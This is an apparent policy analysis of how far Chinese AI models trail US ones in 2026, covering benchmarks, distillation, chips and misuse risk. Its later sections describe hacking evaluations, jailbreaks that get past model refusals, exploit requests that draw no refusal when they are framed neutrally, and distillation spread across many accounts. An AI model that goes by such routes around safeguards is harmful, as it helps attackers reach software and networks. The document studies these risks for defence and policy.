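- On SWE-Bench Verified, it solved 56% of the problems. GPT-5 solved 63%, and Claude Opus 4, which was by then more than five months old, solved 67%.

So the same Chinese model was less than three months behind in competition mathematics and more than five months behind in software engineering.

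DeepSeek V4 Pro followed in April 2026. CAISI estimated that it was about eight months behind, while DeepSeek reported results level with those of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The table lists CAISI's scores in areas other than hacking and adds Opus 4.6 because DeepSeek compared V4 Pro with it.

| Test | Subject | Access to questions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
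| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | Public | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | Public | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | Public | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | Public | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| FrontierScience | Science | Public | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | Public | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | Held-out | 79% | 63% | 46% |
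| PortBench | Software | Held-out | 78% | 60% | 44% |

DeepSeek's claim holds on the six public tests, where V4 Pro averages 88% and Opus 4.6 averages 87%. On the two held-out tests, V4 Pro scores 16 and 17 points lower than Opus 4.6. The difficulty of the held-out tests is a more likely reason for this gap than memorised answers. Either way, someone who saw only the public scores would have expected the two models to do equally well on unfamiliar work.

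Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and described its coding ability as between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) does not support that claim. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, against 61% for Opus 4.8 and 60% for the older Opus 4.6. It did no better than DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had scored 44%. CAISI does not seem to have handicapped the model, since it used a prompt supplied by Z.ai for the mathematics tests, which raised GLM-5.2's scores by 5 to 10%.

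CAISI's estimate of the lag nevertheless fell from eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro to six for GLM-5.2. Some of that fall may come from a change of tests. The July results omit ARC-AGI-2, one of the tests on which DeepSeek had done worst, and add a second hacking test. UK AISI's and Epoch AI's figures are better evidence that the lag shortened in 2026, because these are only two estimates and they come from different sets of tests.

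### Kimi K3, July 2026

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and showed it two days later at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Share prices fell, as they had after R1. Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that US AI policy was at "a crucial crossroads". US officials suggested sanctions over alleged theft of US models.

Some people who declared the US lead gone had good reasons for alarm. Kimi K3 led in front-end coding, which anyone can judge by looking at the web page a model produces, and on the Artificial Analysis index it was only one to two months behind US models with similar scores. It was also the second Chinese surprise in a month, after GLM-5.2 topped a global ranking for agentic coding, in which models write and run software with little help. Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, said Kimi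 K3 showed that this success "was not a one-off", according to ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).

Kimi K3 was four to five months behind on Epoch AI's index of general ability, so the claim is wrong on that measure. The model also trailed in hard mathematics and hacking.

It is less clear whether Kimi K3 marked a lasting acceleration. Moonshot gained about six points on Epoch AI's index in the three months after Kimi K2.6, nearly twice the frontier's usual rate. The analyst scaling01 doubted that this pace would last, arguing that the field has had at most two breaks in trend in about five years. Reasoning models caused one in late 2024, and agentic models may have caused another with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Neither came from making models bigger, while Kimi K3's most obvious novelty was its size, a little under twice that of DeepSeek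 V4 Pro. Single jumps are also common. OpenAI gained more than four points in the four weeks between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 Pro, and nobody expected it to keep up that pace.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was more pessimistic than most Americans. A week after the launch, Li (2026), in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*, reported his view that the Chinese industry was 6 to 18 months behind, mainly because it lacked computing power. Liang competes with Moonshot, and he was talking about a whole industry and its chips, not just one model's test scores. Still, even 6 months was a larger gap than most tests showed for Kimi K3.

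### 3% in October, nine months in November

Two reports from the autumn of 2026 seem to contradict each other. In October, China Daily put the gap between US and Chinese models at around 3%, the smallest on record. In November, Ahmed warned that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind.

The 3% comes from Bloomberg Intelligence. The gap it reports averaged 10 to 15% over the year before June 2026, but fell to 9% in May, 6% in June and about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. ChinaTechNews mentions the firm's figures alongside LiveBench, a public ranking of language models, so they are probably differences between scores on a test of that kind. If so, the gap shrinks as the best models approach full marks, even if Chinese models are not catching up in ability. The fall from 15% to 3% is too large to dismiss, but a 3% gap does not mean Chinese models have 97% of the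 ability of US ones.

In the 30 days to 7 October, V4.1 Flash also processed about 85 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, more than any other model there. OpenRouter gives developers access to many companies' models, but it handles only part of the market's usage, and developers choose models by price as well as quality.

The nine-month figure is a worst-case forecast, not a measurement of the gap in late 2026. According to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026), researchers at DeepSeek estimated in October that they were three to six months behind the top US models, and that the gap could grow to nine months if they entirely lost the ability to distil US models. Ahmed's article appeared a day later with the same number and causes, so it very likely draws on the same estimate.

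The two reports are therefore compatible. A model can come within 3% of the leader on a public ranking and still be three to six months behind in general ability, and its developers can fear that the lag will grow.

By December there were signs that the lag might grow. Moonshot had released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, and DeepSeek had updated V4.1 Flash, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was already out. Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026) reported that both Chinese companies had used it to train their new models. Z.ai had planned to launch GLM-5.5, a model with 3 trillion parameters, in November, but The News International reported that the launch could slip into 2027. Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, which is a quarter of the size. The lag grows each month that a Chinese flagship is late while US companies keep releasing models.

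### The main estimates together

| Source | Date | Models compared | Method | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stanford HAI | May 2023 | GPT-4 and best Chinese model | Arena votes | Over 300 points |
| Stanford HAI | February 2025 | Best US and Chinese models | Arena votes | Near parity |
| Stanford HAI | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 and Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview | Arena votes | 39 points |
| Epoch AI | 2023 to 2025 | Best US and Chinese models | Index of many tests | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
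| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Best closed and open-weight models | Index of many tests | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US frontier | Item response theory | About 8 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and US frontier | Item response theory | About 6 months |
| UK AISI, in NDTV | 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and closed frontier models | Comparison with earlier models | 4 to 7 months |
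| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3 and US frontier | Epoch AI's index, nearest US models | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in ChinaTechNews | June 2026 | Top US and Chinese models | Ranking scores | 6% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in China Daily | After September 2026 | Top US and Chinese models | Ranking scores | About 3% |
| DeepSeek researchers, in The News International | October 2026 | DeepSeek and top US models | Internal estimate | 3 to 6 months |

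There is good evidence that several Chinese companies have reached near parity with US models on some visible tasks. It comes from voters, public rankings and CAISI's own mathematics results. There is equally good evidence that Chinese models trail by some months in general ability. Two governments, an independent research group and DeepSeek's own researchers all find a lag, even though they have different reasons to want a large or a small number. Their central estimates for 2026 mostly fall between four and eight months. The evidence is much weaker for a precise number, or for any claim about whether the lag was growing or shrinking at the end of the year.

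### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the disagreement between measurements comes from the type of task they test. Chinese models do best on questions with short answers that a computer can check, and worst on tasks that take many steps with tools. Yu Xiaohui, a former president of a Chinese government research academy, similarly told China Daily that Chinese models were broadly comparable with the best foreign ones in basic capabilities, and sometimes better in Chinese, but weaker in demanding reasoning and tool use.

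The measured gap between US and Chinese models depends at least as much on a test's difficulty as on its subject, so the same models can look level on one mathematics test and months behind on another. Chinese models match US ones on school mathematics competitions, where all of them score above 90%. On the first three tiers of FrontierMath, which are far harder, Aigazine reported that Chinese open-weight models trailed by about seven months in a comparison of models up to GPT-5.2, and that the gap widened as the problems got harder.

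Test difficulty probably also explains much of the difference between CAISI's results on public and held-out tests. A tester would need equally difficult public and private versions of the same test to separate the effect of difficulty from that of memorised answers.

The Arena votes and the 3% figure are about right for a business that wants a chatbot or a web page, and the difference between countries hardly matters for those uses. The estimates of four to eight months are the relevant ones for anyone worried about what models can do on long, difficult and unfamiliar tasks. The held-out results suggest that it is safer to plan for the upper half of that range.

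### Models that the public cannot use

Nearly all these estimates compare released models, and including unreleased ones can change the gap considerably.

In late February 2026, Anthropic's staff were already using a version of Claude Mythos Preview. Its score on Epoch AI's index was later estimated by scaling01 at 161. The best public US model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 156.6, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, scored 148.2. The gap was about 8 points between released models and about 13 with Mythos Preview included. Mythos Preview's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro equals nearly four months of progress at the frontier's recent pace, so the true lag may have been 50% longer than the lag between released models. The estimate of 161 is rough, and the version in use in February may have been weaker than the one Anthropic launched in April.

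An advantage of this kind is largest just before a launch and then fades. Mythos Preview lost most of its lead over publicly available models about two weeks after its limited launch, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. In tests by CAISI, which had access to both, GPT-5.5 scored 78% on PortBench against 80% for Mythos Preview and did slightly better on graduate science questions, though it was well behind on SWE-Bench Verified, at 81% against 90%.

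Chinese companies also have unreleased models, including GLM-5.5, which is publicly known. Comparing only released Chinese models with everything US companies have would therefore overstate the gap. But US companies have more computing power to train models in parallel, and at least one has kept a model from general release because of what it could do. Unreleased models probably make the US lead larger than the public figures show, by an amount that varies from weeks to a few months.

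Mythos Preview is a useful fixed point of comparison for tracking China's progress. By July 2026, no Chinese model had reached its level of general ability. GLM-5.2 matched it in competition mathematics but scored 75% on SWE-Bench Verified, compared with 90% for Mythos Preview, and 42% on PortBench, compared with 80%. Kimi K3 scored 157.3 on Epoch AI's index, nearly four points below Mythos Preview, and even the top of its margin of error, 159.7, was below Mythos Preview's estimated score.

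The answer is less clear for the Chinese models of the autumn. In October, DeepSeek's researchers said they were three to six months behind. If they were right, their best work at that point matched US models from April to July, roughly when Mythos Preview appeared. Moonshot's trend line also pointed to a match in late December. A match around the end of 2026 is therefore plausible, but a 3% gap on a public ranking is not evidence of one. PortBench would be the better test, and the best Chinese models had stayed at little more than half of Mythos Preview's score on it.

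## Why the gap stays small and what could widen it

Chinese companies have stayed within months of the US frontier while spending far less. In 2025, US companies invested about ten times as much in data centres as Chinese ones, according to a Rhodium Group estimate cited in BOFIT's *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), a Bank of Finland review. If hardware alone decided how good models are, the US lead should be longer than it is.

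### Why following is cheaper than leading

A company at the frontier has to find out what works and pay for failed experiments. A follower already knows a result is possible and usually has some idea of how the leader got it. DeepSeek's R1 came only four months after OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model. Chow describes "fast following" as a Chinese strategy.

Methods spread even when the leader tries to keep them secret. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, points out that a training secret may fit in a few sentences, and that researchers take such secrets with them when they change employers. Some secrets are stolen, as in 2023, when an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details of how the company develops its technology.

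Waiting also saves money, because better training methods reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls this the compute efficiency gain. Estimates of how quickly this requirement falls vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three that agree on a three- to fourfold fall each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets 16-fold or 60-fold from the same data, depending on the averaging method, and forecasts about 20-fold over the next year.

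Such rates are easy to get wrong. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for models that match earlier ones with less computing power. It warns that a careless version of this method could take a fivefold difference between two models released a month apart, extend it to twelve months, and report an improvement of 5^12 a year.

A simple formula shows what these rates mean for a follower. Suppose the leader trains with k times as much computing power, and the amount needed for a fixed ability falls by a factor of a each year. If the follower's own computing power stays the same, it can match the leader's model after

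wait in years = log(k) / log(a)

If the follower's computing power also grows by a factor of g each year, a × g replaces a. For a tenfold shortfall (k = 10), the waits are:

| Yearly fall in computing power needed | Follower's computing power stays the same | Follower's computing power triples each year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3-fold | 25 months | 13 months |
| 20-fold | 9 months | 7 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 5 months |

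Most estimates of the actual lag in 2026 were between four and eight months, so the slow rates alone can't explain it. Either the fast rates are more accurate for companies that are catching up, or Chinese companies have help that the slow rates leave out. Both could be true, because the fast estimates compare finished models, so they include every saving, even from learning from a rival's model.

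The tenfold figure is also rough. By Luong's figures, xAI trained Grok 4 with about 33 times as much computing power as Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max. Using that ratio instead would make the waits about 50% longer.

Chinese companies could still follow US companies cheaply even if they never copied another answer from a US model. But following always leaves them some distance behind, so it can't explain how China might take the lead.

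### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model, keeps the useful answers, and trains a weaker model on them. For example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to improve one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Reuters found this and other cases in more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation was attractive because developers could reuse the result of one expensive query.

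Distillation is common and not illegal. Google uses it to make its smaller Gemini models from its larger ones, and academics use it routinely. The dispute is about permission, since OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing models. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, the US companies' industry body, distinguishes authorised distillation from the "adversarial" kind.

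In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In a memo on 23 April, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief science adviser, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation, as PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026) reported. He promised to share information with US companies, help them coordinate their defences and explore ways to hold the foreign companies accountable. But he also accepted that the copies match US models only on select benchmarks and do not fully replicate them, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*.

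On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA went further, naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai and calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' AI strategy. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that they accused Moonshot of distilling 18 US models, including Claude Fable 5, to train Kimi K2 and K3. The agencies said companies hid the origin of their requests by spreading them over many accounts and resellers. Some requests asked a model to narrate the reasoning behind an answer, which US companies normally hide. The agencies were more cautious about Beijing's role, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

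China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, a US official told Reuters. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) sets out the Chinese case at length. It points out that Stanford and Berkeley researchers trained early models on the outputs of OpenAI's models, and nobody called that theft. It also argues that a model trained on another model's answers can learn to reproduce them on particular tasks, but can't learn how the other model's network is built or how to run it cheaply, which is where Chinese companies have innovated most. This is a good argument against the idea that Chinese models are mere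 copies. The paper's example of the US coding company Cursor is weaker, because Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, whose weights Moonshot had published for others to use, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI had restricted the use of their models' answers.

US companies' records and Chinese researchers' own papers provide strong evidence that Chinese companies distil US models, but there is much less evidence about how much it helps. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in their answer, since the US government is considering penalties and the Chinese companies want to avoid them.

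Independent specialists are closer to the second view. Toner thinks distillation is unlikely to be the sole or even primary factor, because it can speed up or replace only some stages of training. Chan also says distillation can improve models only to a limited extent (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, 2026).

US agencies said Z.ai extracted billions of tokens, a small amount compared with the 36 trillion Alibaba used to train Qwen3-Max. This comparison probably understates the effect of the extracted text, because a worked solution to a hard problem can teach a model far more than the same amount of ordinary web text.

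The most useful estimate comes from DeepSeek's own researchers, who say that losing distillation entirely could increase their lag from at most six months to nine. If they are right, distillation saves them at least three months, a large part of the present gap, but they would still be less than a year behind without it.

### Chinese efficiency gains

Scarce chips pushed Chinese companies to get more out of each one. Yutong Zhang, Moonshot's president, said the company "didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute", according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026).

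Much of the saving comes from a design called mixture of experts, which divides a model into many parts and runs only a few of them for each token. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them at a time, about 3%. One of Alibaba's Qwen models uses 22 billion of its 235 billion.

Chinese companies have also reduced the computation needed for attention, the step in which a model compares each piece of text with the others. In the original design, doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples this computation. DeepSeek's version, which Z.ai has adopted, makes fewer comparisons. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, quotes the analyst Brendan Burke as saying that Chinese algorithms reduce the complexity of these calculations "by an order of magnitude". The reduction applies only to attention, so the model's total computation falls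 by less.

A third saving comes from storing numbers less precisely. Moonshot built Kimi K2 Thinking to use four bits for many of its weights instead of the usual 16, so those weights need a quarter of the memory. Chan notes that extremely low precision can make a model worse.

Prices suggest that these factors together make a difference. Fortune (2026) reported that Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, compared with $50 for Claude Fable 5. Ameya Kanitkar, whose company Larridin tracks how businesses use AI, told Osmonbekov that Chinese models handled about 75% of engineering tasks "reasonably well" at a fifth of the cost of US ones.

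Prices are an imperfect guide to efficiency, though. Chinese local governments have offered to halve some data centres' power bills, and BOFIT describes the industry's profitability as weak, so some of the discount probably comes from subsidies or thin margins. The discount is also smaller for models near the frontier. Kimi K3's price in July was more than four times the $3.48 per million output tokens that DeepSeek charged for V4 Pro in April.

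The best-known efficiency figure is the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for training the model behind R1. US agencies object that this leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation. The objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to the design improvements, which DeepSeek published and others have used.

Chinese companies publish their efficiency methods, which limits how far those methods can close the gap. Mixture of experts is now standard in leading models everywhere, and US companies are working on low-precision formats too. Once a US company adopts a Chinese method, it gets the same efficiency gain on far more hardware. Efficiency has kept Chinese companies from falling further behind, but it would give them a lasting advantage only if they kept finding improvements faster than US companies could copy them.

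### Export controls and the chip shortage

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines needed to make them. The Dutch company ASML can't sell China its most advanced lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. Chinese factories have to print these circuits in several passes on older machines, which spoils more chips and raises the cost of each one.

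Even so, Chinese chipmakers are growing quickly. Chan reports that Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its latest Ascend chips in 2026, and Cambricon expected to make 500,000 chips. Domestic chips made up 41% of the Chinese market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone held at least 90% before 2023. Individual Chinese chips are well behind Nvidia's best, so Huawei links hundreds of its chips into one system, which uses more power.

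Training models on Huawei chips seems to be harder than running finished ones. DeepSeek tried to train V4 on Huawei chips and failed, which significantly delayed the model, according to Lawfare. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's to answer users' requests.

Chinese companies can still use US chips in other ways. They own older chips, obtain others through smugglers, and in some cases rent computing power in foreign data centres. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department moved to restrict this renting. Overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies must now identify their end users, and exporters need additional licences to sell chips to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The rule is too new to have affected any model released by early December.

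People disagree about whether the controls have worked. The lag did not grow in the first three and a half years of the controls, but nobody knows how small it would be without them. Chan thinks the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term and may speed up China's chip industry in the long term.

The formula suggests why their effect on the lag may be modest. If the US advantage in training power tripled from 10 to 30 times, the wait would grow by only about half. The advantage would have to reach 100 times to double the wait.

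That advantage could still grow. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026). Alibaba's planned AI investment comes to about $4.4 billion a quarter. Larger US models are now arriving, while Z.ai has postponed its largest. But Chinese spending is growing too, with Tencent nearly tripling its investment in the second quarter of 2026.

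### Training one model and running millions of copies

Moonshot stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions three days after announcing Kimi K3. TechNode's *Kimi K3 overwhelms capacity just days after launch, suspends new consumer subscriptions* (2026) reported that requests had far exceeded the company's forecasts within 48 hours, pushing its computers close to their limit. Moonshot planned to reopen subscriptions gradually as it added capacity, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (Jul. 20)* (2026).

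This shows that Moonshot lacked the chips to serve its customers, though people often cite it as proof that China lacks the chips to compete. Moonshot had enough computing power to train a model close to the frontier, but too little to meet demand for it. A company trains a model once, but running it takes hardware for every user and every copy, for as long as people want to use it.

Open weights get around part of this shortage. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that other companies can run Kimi K3 on their own machines, so their computing power extends the model's reach. The number of copies running therefore isn't limited by how many chips Moonshot owns.

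But borrowed computing capacity abroad is of little use to a government or company that wants to run a million AI agents on its own projects. It needs chips it controls, and the United States has about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing power, according to Just Security.

### If leaders withhold models or AI speeds up research

A follower can only distil a model it can access. If a US company kept its best model internal, Chinese companies would have to learn from older ones and would know less about what they were trying to match. The lag would then probably grow, although comparisons of released models might not show it.

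US companies pay for their chips by selling access to their models, so withholding the models would cost them revenue. They can try to block distillers and serve everyone else, but Toner warns that stricter detection would also catch legitimate customers. In their September advisory, the agencies suggested giving suspected distillers subtly altered answers without telling them. Customers who were wrongly suspected would then get worse answers and have no way to know. Blocking has not worked well so far. DeepSeek and Moonshot reportedly still distilled GPT-6 Astra for their autumn models.

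A larger change would come if AI took over much of AI research. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a developer that divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. In the model, the pace of progress rises with the square root of the computing power spent on research, so a tenfold advantage would make progress a little over three times as fast, if both sides' AI models were equally good at research.

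US and Chinese AI would not stay equally good for long, because better AI speeds up research. In the model, capability takes about 15 months to reach the halfway point of its scale and about 3 more to reach the top. A follower three months behind would be halfway when the leader finished, so the same lag in months would mean a far larger gap in ability. These numbers depend on the assumption, which nobody has measured, that the most capable AI does research ten times as fast as an AI that has only automated coding, given the same hardware.

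Hardware may limit this acceleration. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that improvements in training methods have so far favoured very large training runs. Better methods discovered by AI would therefore bring only limited gains until the leader had enough chips to use them. A follower would reach this limit sooner, and might lack the computing power to benefit from the leader's methods even if it learned them within weeks.

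Theft could erase such a lead overnight. Toner estimates that a leading model's weights fit in a file of several terabytes. Whoever copied that file would have the model's abilities without the months of research or the cost of training, though they would still need their own chips to run it.

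## Misuse: how fast dangerous abilities become available to anyone

Chinese companies choose to publish the weights of models that are usually within months of the US frontier. This makes the models' abilities available to everybody, whereas a thief who copies a leading model's weights gives its abilities to only one more group.

So far, the most dangerous abilities have tended to appear first in closed US models, whose developers can monitor and block misuse. Some months later, another company releases an open-weight model with similar abilities. Defenders have those months to prepare, because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once it is released.

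### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis published by Anthropic, describes Claude Mythos Preview as the first AI model that could build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish by itself. In April 2026, Anthropic therefore gave the model only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 security flaws in important software.

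Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. At first only trusted partners could use it (*The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here*, 2026), but by early September anyone could download the weights. Anthropic then measured how often GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview could turn software vulnerabilities into working attacks. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Blanco, *GLM-5.3*, 2026), a difference that could easily be chance. An ability that Anthropic had judged too risky for general release was therefore free to download about five months after that judgment.

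OpenAI took a similar precaution in September. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that the company planned to release its Astra model broadly but limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first. A developer that publishes weights can't restrict access this way, because everyone who downloads the model gets all of its abilities.

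Defenders face dangerous abilities as soon as any company releases a capable open-weight model. If nine developers keep their dangerous models closed and a tenth publishes one, attackers will use the published model, and they can aim it at targets in either country. The United States and China are therefore both exposed to the least protected release, whichever country it comes from.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, makes a broader version of this argument in *Import AI 465*. He points out that most AI safety policy ideas assume that a few companies run the powerful models and can intervene when someone abuses them. He thinks this assumption no longer holds once open models are as strong as Kimi K3. He also expects such models to bring large benefits, including a boom in new businesses.

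### The joint test of Kimi K3

In July 2026, shortly before Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights, UK AISI and CAISI used two tests to measure how well the model could hack.

ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, tests AI models on 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it. It then has to build an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to attack, and make it as powerful as it can. The model earns credit for each milestone, from crashing the software to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. Because the model can see the patch, the test resembles an attack on people who haven't installed an update yet.

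The other test was the simulated company network with a 32-step attack path. Each model got ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. The table combines the agencies' figures with the more exact ExploitBench scores in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber*.

| Result | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench score | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
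| Tasks with arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 20 on average | 0 | 0 |
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

Kimi K3 was much weaker than the best US models. It completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable US models did so in six and seven. Even so, the agencies concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it a way in.

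An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.9^n, or 65% for ten attempts and 90% for 22. However, one success in ten is a very rough estimate of the true rate, and in a real network failed attempts might alert somebody.

The agencies called their results preliminary, and Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run. The network result probably overstates what Kimi K3 could do against a well-run company, because the simulated network had no defenders or security software, it contained a deliberate route for the attacker, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero successes in 41 tasks doesn't prove that the model can never achieve code execution, since a model with a true success rate of up to about 7% could plausibly score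 zero.

The 20-to-0 result also overstates how much more help a criminal would get from the US models. The agencies switched off the US system-level safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's own safeguards blocked none of the attacks. For someone who can't get past the US filters, the US lead could disappear.

Kimi K3 did much worse at hacking than its general scores suggest. The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible reason. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so anyone training a model on Claude's answers would collect few examples of hacking. If that is right, safeguards on closed models also slow the spread of dangerous skills to open ones. But GLM-5.3, released a month later, nearly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits, so any such protection didn't last long.

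### How far open-weight models trail in hacking

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open-weight models lag the best closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, but it covers only hacking. The two ends of the newer range come from different kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the simulated company network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. UK AISI puts more weight on the short tasks because it has more of them. However, a real intrusion looks more like the network test, so the lag for complete attacks may be longer than four months.

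Testers have since put GLM-5.3 in much the same range. NIST estimated that it was around four months behind the leading US systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Barry estimated a longer lag in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. These estimates fit Anthropic's result, because a model can match Mythos Preview, from April, and still trail the leading US systems, which have improved since then. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a slightly different test.

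After a joint investigation by two US House committees, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported the more alarming conclusion that it was no longer safe to assume Chinese models were six months behind in areas such as hacking. Some measurements support this, but Epoch AI's index still puts the best open-weight model about six months behind. For someone planning defences, whether the gap is four or seven months matters less than the fact that many organisations take longer than either to replace old systems.

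Price also affects how much attackers can do. UK AISI estimated that one full attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Claude attempt.

### Safeguards on cyber and biology

Safeguards on Chinese models have improved since 2025, mainly against openly malicious requests. In September 2025, NIST reported that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of such requests when testers used a common jailbreak (wording meant to get around a model's refusals), compared with 8% for the US models in the same test.

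When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in July 2026, the model refused most of 30 clearly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. When it did answer, the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

Those refusals depended on how the request looked. When CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten exploit-building tasks without an openly criminal purpose, it never refused. This is a hard problem for every developer, because security professionals also build exploits to test their own systems, and their requests can look the same as an attacker's. The developer of a closed model can use other information to tell legitimate users from attackers, such as who the customer is and what the account has done recently, but the developer of a downloaded model has none of this information.

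In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested but more often than the US ones. Its answers also contained more of the requested detail. CAISI measured whether the model answered and how detailed the answers were, but not whether they were correct. A wrong answer would therefore have counted as a safeguard failure, even though it might not help anyone do harm.

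The best models also outperform PhD-level experts on open-ended biology and chemistry questions and on solving problems in laboratory work, according to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. That result covers frontier models generally, so it doesn't show how much GLM-5.2 could help someone planning a biological attack. An attacker would also need materials and practical skill that no model can supply. But defenders have less chance to catch up in biology than in software, where they can send out an update. Developing and distributing a vaccine for a new disease usually takes far longer than four to seven months.

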